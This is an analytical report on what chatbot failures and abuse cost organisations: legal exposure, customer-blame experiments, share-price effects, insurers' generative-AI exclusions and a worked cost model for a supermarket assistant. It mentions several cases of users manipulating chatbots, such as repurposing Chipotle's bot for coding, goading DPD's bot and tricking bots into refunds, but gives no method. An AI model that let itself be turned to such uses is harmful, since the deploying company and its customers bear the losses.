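The closest thing to a test case is ChipotlAI Max, a program that ran a coding assistant on Chipotle's ordering bot. Gizmodo asked two legal experts whether its maker, Rob Dezendorf, had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 American law against unauthorised access to computers. Both thought it highly unlikely, because anyone can use the chatbot for free. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, pointed out that nobody had guessed a password, and compared Dezendorf's use of the bot to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco.

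Chipotle would have a better claim under its terms of use, which forbid people to alter its services except as needed for the services' intended purpose. The law professor Yafit Lev-Aritz thought that connecting the bot to a coding tool clearly went beyond customer support. But Chipotle would have to show what it had lost, and she thought its costs had hardly changed. A company that wants to rely on its terms should therefore record how much computing each heavy user consumes.

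Lev-Aritz saw more risk in Dezendorf's invitation to do the same to other companies' chatbots. The instructions on his page are evidence of intent, which could strengthen a case under the computer fraud law, and each new target is another company that could sue. These are only opinions that two people gave a reporter, but they suggest that somebody who types a coding question into a chat window faces little legal risk, and that building a tool and recruiting others increases it.

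DeMarco's reasoning would not protect the people who took over Instagram accounts, because those accounts belonged to others. Users who make sexual images of real people may also commit a crime. The British government said on 12 January 2026 that a law against creating such images with AI would come into force that week. By early March, Irish police had 244 open investigations into images from Grok, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material.

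Customers who lie to get a refund are committing fraud, whether they lie to a person or a machine. England's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to any system designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without a human involved, so a shopper can't escape it by arguing that nobody was deceived. Proving the lie is harder. If 70 people tell the same story about a broken jar of lasagne sauce, most of them are probably lying, but the supermarket would have to show which ones. At £20 each, it would spend far more on lawyers than it could recover, so it will probably just close their accounts or refuse their next claims.

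## How do reputation, insurance and law change what organisations deploy?

An organisation that closes a chatbot after an embarrassing answer loses whatever the tool was saving, so it needs to estimate what the embarrassment costs. Legal payouts can be small, as when Air Canada paid about 800 Canadian dollars to a customer its chatbot had misled. Damage to reputation is harder to measure, and researchers have looked for it in experiments, share prices and companies' reports to investors.

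### How customers judge a company when its software fails

In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) ran eight experiments in which people read about a company's mistake, attributed to either employees or an algorithm. In one, 157 American adults read about an electronics retailer whose charity campaign had referred to Covid-19 as the "Chinese Virus". They could then donate part of their $1.50 fee through the retailer. Those who read that an algorithm had designed the advertisement gave 21 cents on average, compared with 8 cents for those who read that managers had. Srinivasan and Abi think people see a program as less able to intend what it does, so they blame it less and are easier on the company.

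This leniency disappeared when the algorithm seemed more human. The table gives people's average attitude to the company, where a higher score is better.

| Mistake | Employee | Plain algorithm | More human-seeming algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investment firm loses clients' money | 3.63 | 4.25 | 3.74 (a program named Charles) |
| Twitter shows users offensive posts | 4.20 | 4.76 | 4.21 (it learns from data) |
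| A fashion retailer picks unsuitable clothes | 3.37, or 3.48 if the stylist consulted the customer | 3.82 | 3.41 (it consults the customer) |

Most branded chatbots talk with customers and run on machine learning, and many have a name. Customers will therefore probably react to a chatbot's mistake much as they would to an employee's. The evidence is indirect, because each experiment gave the algorithm only one of these traits and none involved someone tricking it. People also gave their ratings soon after reading about the mistake, so the experiments can't show how long their annoyance would last.

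Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues found in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble* that customers punish a company more for a chatbot's failure than for a person's. In their first experiment, 286 business students imagined that a restaurant's assistant had failed to book them a table, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they would avoid the restaurant. The average rating was 5.31 for a human assistant, 5.62 for a chatbot with a name and a human manner, and 5.95 for a plain chatbot.

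The chatbots and the human differed clearly only when the dinner was for a wedding anniversary. Most of that gap came from people forgiving the human more readily when the evening was important. The human's score fell from 5.54 for an ordinary dinner to 5.04 for the anniversary, while the human-like chatbot's barely changed (5.63 to 5.61) and the plain chatbot's rose only from 5.86 to 6.02. Kuanr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a chatbot's failure does more damage when the service matters more.

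It is less clear whether a human manner helps a chatbot's owner. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) describes an experiment with 419 angry participants. They thought worse of the company when a human-like chatbot failed to solve their problem than when a less human-like one failed, but the chatbot's manner made no difference if it solved the problem. A human-like chatbot seems to raise expectations, which may matter more to someone who is already angry.

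In both studies the chatbot failed to help, so the studies are better evidence about a chatbot that turns customers away than about one that writes a rude poem.

### Whom the public blames

When a chatbot makes mistakes, people mostly blame the company using it. Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests* reports a YouGov survey of 18,000 people in 17 markets. Asked who was most responsible for a chatbot's accuracy, 54 per cent chose the company using it, 26 per cent the developer and 3 per cent the customers. In the same survey, 71 per cent would hold a company responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, nearly as many as the 76 per cent who would do so for errors by its customer service staff.

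YouGov asked about wrong information, and people might well blame a customer who had spent an hour provoking the chatbot. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a company blames its customers. They showed 586 Americans a news story about an invented airline's chatbot failure, then a statement in which the airline blamed its customers. When the statement showed them no sympathy, the airline's reputation averaged 3.96 out of 7 if the news had also blamed customers and 3.46 if it had blamed somebody else. With a sympathetic version of the statement, the airline's reputation averaged about 4.3 in both cases.

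Every statement in the experiment blamed the customers, so the experiment can't show whether an apology would have worked better. It does suggest that a company with good evidence of abuse should still express some concern for its customers, especially if journalists have already decided that the company was at fault.

Promising more human supervision may not help either. In another of Srinivasan and Abi's experiments, people read that an algorithm's mistake had caused a cruise-control fault in Fiat Chrysler cars. Their attitude to the company was better when it promised more technological supervision (4.71) than when it promised more human supervision (4.13). This is weak evidence about chatbots, because a cruise-control fault is very different from a chatbot swearing.

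### Share prices and warnings to investors

Investors seem to react to AI failures. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies lost value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

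*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term share-price loss of 21 per cent, after allowing for movements in the wider market. The study covers only five American firms, so one company in serious trouble could account for most of that figure. A rude chatbot is unlikely to cut a company's share price by a fifth. Google's $109 billion fall in market value after Bard's mistake about a telescope is also a poor guide for a parcel firm, because investors thought Google's future depended on the product.

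Most large American companies now warn investors about AI. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72 per cent of S&P 500 companies listed it as a material risk, up from 12 per cent in 2023. Harm to reputation was the most common concern, at 38 per cent. Only 42 companies, or about 8 per cent, mentioned mistakes by AI tools that customers use. The 2025 share listing AI as a risk later rose to 83 per cent, according to PR Newswire's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* (2026).

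These warnings are weak evidence of actual damage. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) points out that companies write them defensively. An extra paragraph takes almost no effort and may help if shareholders later sue, so lawyers have good reason to add one once competitors have.

### Are off-topic pranks harmless?

CX Foundation claims that a chatbot's blunder is a serious crisis of trust only if it involves prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. Its example is Chipotle, where people responded to the coding story with jokes. Gap's case also fits, since EMARKETER saw relatively little fallout when Gap's chatbot talked about sex toys. DPD's AI chat seemed to be back within days. None of these companies has reported losing customers over a prank, though they would have little reason to announce it.

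The claim is mostly right about chatbots that sell burritos or clothes, but its list of four subjects should also include children, pictures of real people and elections. Grok's pictures of women and children involved none of the original four, unless a photograph counts as personal data, and they did more harm than any other case in this field. The Swedish Moderates' video involved none of them either, and the party withdrew the tool.

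An incident can also involve a price and still be trivial, as the one-dollar Chevrolet was. A better measure of seriousness is probably how many people lost something they can't easily get back. Meta's chatbot produced no memorable answer, but about 20,000 people may have lost control of their Instagram accounts.

### Insurers start to exclude generative AI

Many businesses have general liability insurance, which pays claims when the business injures someone or damages their property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. In the United States, many of these policies use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk.

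In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the definition, which covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text, images and audio. This would include nearly every chatbot and image generator, but probably not a bot that only picks from replies written by staff.

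The broadest of the three insurance exclusions covers injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A narrower one, set out in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), covers only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes injury and damage arising out of generative AI from separate product liability cover.

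The table shows what the first two would mean for a shop's chatbot. The rest of the policy also affects whether an insurer pays.

| What goes wrong | Ordinary policy | With the broad exclusion | With the narrow exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's advice injures a shopper | May pay | Won't pay | May pay |
| The chatbot defames a rival shop | May pay | Won't pay | Won't pay |
| Customers trick it into paying refunds | Won't normally pay | Won't pay | Won't pay |
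| A rude poem goes viral | Won't pay | Won't pay | Won't pay |

The exclusions therefore don't change coverage for the incidents that get the most attention, because general liability insurance never covered an owner's embarrassment or the money it lost on refunds. They matter most for rare, serious claims by other people, which a small company may be unable to pay itself.

Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. That is few compared with the number of American businesses with liability cover, but Insurance Journal reports that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusion forms. Insurers outside America also use ISO's wording, and according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, commercial insurers have moved from discussing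 AI exclusions to using them.

Replacement cover is harder to find. Rosanes found no policy from a state-licensed insurer that would restore the cover the exclusion removes. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it, and that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in this gap in cover, but the other reports are consistent with her account.

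The law firm Fenwick compares this with insurance against cyberattacks. Ordinary policies at first didn't mention cyberattacks. Insurers then excluded them, and later sold separate cyber policies. If AI follows the same path, owners will eventually be able to buy cover, but insurers will probably first ask them how they have tested and limited the tool.

Many policies don't mention AI at all, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects AI exclusions to cause disputes too. Suppose a kettle shop's chatbot invents a safety tip, an employee copies it into a leaflet, and a customer who follows it burns a hand. The shop could argue that the injury arose out of the employee's failure to check the tip, and the insurer could reply that there would have been no tip without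 the chatbot.

None of the owners in the cases above gave insurance as a reason for changing or withdrawing a tool. That isn't surprising, because the exclusions are less than a year old, but they could still affect design. A shop that can't insure a chatbot's medical or safety advice has a good reason to make it show approved text instead, and the definition gives the owner a modest reason to prefer menus.

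### What owners did next

Owners have responded to incidents in several ways. The table separates those that began with abuse or deliberate testing from plain errors.

| Owner | What set it off | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish Moderates | A broadcaster's test of an unfiltered form | Withdrew the tool |
| Chipotle | Users who wanted code | Narrowed it |
| Gap | Abuse, plus a wrong setting | Repaired it and kept it running |
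| DPD | A customer's goading, plus a faulty update | Switched off the AI, which later seemed to return |
| Woolworths | Plain error | Removed some scripted lines and kept it |
| Malaysia's government | Plain error | Withdrew it, then brought it back a year later |
| McDonald's | Wrong orders in the drive-through | Went back to human staff, then tried a new system |
| Walmart, Target and Macy's | Journalists' tests of a toy | Agreed to stop selling it |

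Organisations rarely abandoned a tool for good because of abuse. Companies that could identify the weakness fixed it and carried on using the tool. The Moderates are the exception, and they had little reason to repair a tool that made party invitations and saved no money. Errors were more likely to lead to long withdrawals, probably because a tool that gets ordinary requests wrong isn't doing its job, and a filter can't fix that. These are only eight well-known cases, so the pattern may not hold for others.

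McDonald's ended its two-year partnership with IBM after testing voice ordering in more than 100 restaurants, according to *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead* (Morris, 2024). Videos on TikTok showed baffled customers receiving nine sweet teas, or butter they hadn't asked for. The customers weren't trying to trick the system. McDonald's didn't give these mistakes as its reason. It said the test had had successes and that it wanted to explore other voice-ordering systems.

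In July 2026, *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems* (Hong, 2026) reported that McDonald's was reintroducing AI ordering at drive-throughs under the name ArchIQ. The handover to humans was therefore a pause between suppliers, and headlines about McDonald's giving up on AI were exaggerated. Customers may be less keen. Hong cites research by the advisory firm Metrigy, which found that about 80 per cent of consumers preferred a human order taker and about 22 per cent preferred AI agents. Businesses believed that about 40 per cent preferred AI agents.

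Retailers can drop a product without changing their own systems. In November 2026 NBC News tested the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat sold as offering safe role play to children as young as three. The toy described massacres and sexual violence in detail. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Walmart, Target and Macy's promised to remove it from their online shops after NBC contacted them. Amazon, which had sold NBC the cat, didn't respond and was still selling it.

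The testers may have asked pointed questions, but a toy for three-year-olds shouldn't answer them whoever is asking, so the case is better classed as a product fault than as abuse. The withdrawals also solved little. NBC had reached almost identical conclusions about AI toys a year earlier, so dropping one toy cat doesn't show that the shops now test such toys before selling them.

Sellers may still be the only companies that anyone can put pressure on. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a £75 talking toy that apparently misheard a BBC reporter's question about the word "sexual" and responded as if she were suicidal. The BBC couldn't find out who made the toy, even after asking the website that sold it. That week, a group of British MPs and peers had written to retailers as well as ministers, asking them to take AI toys off sale until independent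 tests show they are safe.

### Is the tool worth having?

The supermarket assistant from the earlier threat model shows how an owner might weigh these costs. It handles 400,000 conversations a month, or 4.8 million a year. If one conversation in 20 replaces a phone call that would have cost £3, the chain avoids 240,000 calls and saves £720,000 a year, or 15p per conversation. Suppose the vendor, the model and the staff who look after the tool cost £300,000.

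The threat model put the expected yearly cost of incidents at £286,000.

| Size of incident | Examples | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small | False refund claims, a viral answer, free computing, a forged screenshot | £111,000 |
| Medium | A refund trick that spreads, a planted review that misleads shoppers | £45,000 |
| Severe | Thieves copy customers' records, or customers read each other's orders | £130,000 |

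The chain gains £720,000 − £300,000 − £286,000 = £134,000 a year, or just under 3p per conversation.

Viral answers hardly affect this result. They account for £10,000 of the yearly cost, and at £20,000 each, it would take about seven a year to wipe out the gain. The number of phone calls the assistant replaces matters much more. If one conversation in 25 replaced a call, instead of one in 20, the saving would fall to £576,000 and the chain would lose £10,000 a year. Many people may ask the assistant something they would never have phoned about, so counting every conversation as a saving would be a mistake.

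The chain could also offer a narrower tool. The next table is based on the assumption that an assistant that didn't handle refunds would replace 192,000 calls, and one that only answered product questions would replace 120,000. Running costs stay at £300,000. In the last column, the yearly chance of each severe incident is 1 in 25 instead of 1 in 50.

| What the assistant handles | Saving on calls | Expected cost of incidents | Yearly gain | Yearly gain if severe incidents are twice as likely |
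|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, orders and refunds | £720,000 | £286,000 | £134,000 | £4,000 |
| Products and orders | £576,000 | £160,000 | £116,000 | −£14,000 |
| Products only | £360,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |

With the first set of chances, the full assistant is the best choice. If severe incidents are twice as likely, the product-only version is best, because it has no access to records that anyone could steal. The decision depends on whether a data breach happens once in 25 years or once in 50, and the chain has no good way of knowing. Trying the tool in one region for a month would show how many calls it replaces, but not how likely a breach is. The chain would therefore do better to spend money on reducing the size of a breach, for example by deleting old chats and letting the assistant see only recent orders.

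Insurance would help with the loss in the severe row if the chain could get it. The premium would probably be more than £130,000 a year, since insurers have to make a profit, but it would replace a possible £4 million loss with a bill the chain can plan for. A smaller company with the same risk and no cover might reasonably choose the product-only version even if the full version came out ahead in the sums.

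The law could also change the answer. For a chain with a worldwide turnover of £2 billion, the largest possible fine under British consumer law would be £200 million, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of it each year would add £100,000 to the expected annual cost. A regulator would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a chatbot that gave confused answers, but it could impose a fine large enough to matter if the chatbot misled thousands of customers about refunds after the chain had received complaints.

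### Too timid or too early?

Some people complain that organisations' fear of embarrassing screenshots makes branded tools too cautious to be useful. The evidence on costs gives them some support. Pranks at shops and restaurants seem to do little lasting damage, while the experiments show customers turning against companies whose chatbots can't solve their problem. In the supermarket example, each unnecessary refusal that ends in a phone call costs the chain £3. An extra rule that prevented one viral answer a year, costing £20,000, would lose the chain money if it sent more than about 6,700 customers a year to the phone line. Politicians such as Mark Sewards have more reason to be strict, because their opponents can use a single answer against them for years.

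The opposite complaint is that owners launch too early because their customers bear the harm. A shopkeeper who followed the illegal suggestions of New York City's MyCity assistant could have faced a fine or a lawsuit, while the city mainly faced embarrassment. The supermarket's calculation also leaves out harm to customers, because it counts only what the chain pays. If the assistant gives a shopper the wrong allergy information and the shopper never complains, the table shows a cost of zero.

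Liability moves some of this cost back to the owner, but only when people make claims. Jake Moffatt pursued Air Canada for 15 months over a few hundred dollars, and most people would have given up. Insurance exclusions may make owners more cautious, because they would have to pay serious claims themselves. The exclusions could also leave an injured customer with a claim against a small company that cannot pay.

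The two complaints are compatible because they concern different mistakes. An owner learns of a silly answer within hours, from a post seen by thousands, and has every reason to tighten the tool that day. It may never learn of a wrong answer about a benefit or a medicine, and so has no pressure to fix it. Staff could correct some of this imbalance by checking a random sample of ordinary answers every week and contacting the customers who received wrong ones. If two people at the supermarket each spent a day a week on this, at £150 a day, it would cost about £15,600 a year, less than the assumed cost of one viral answer.
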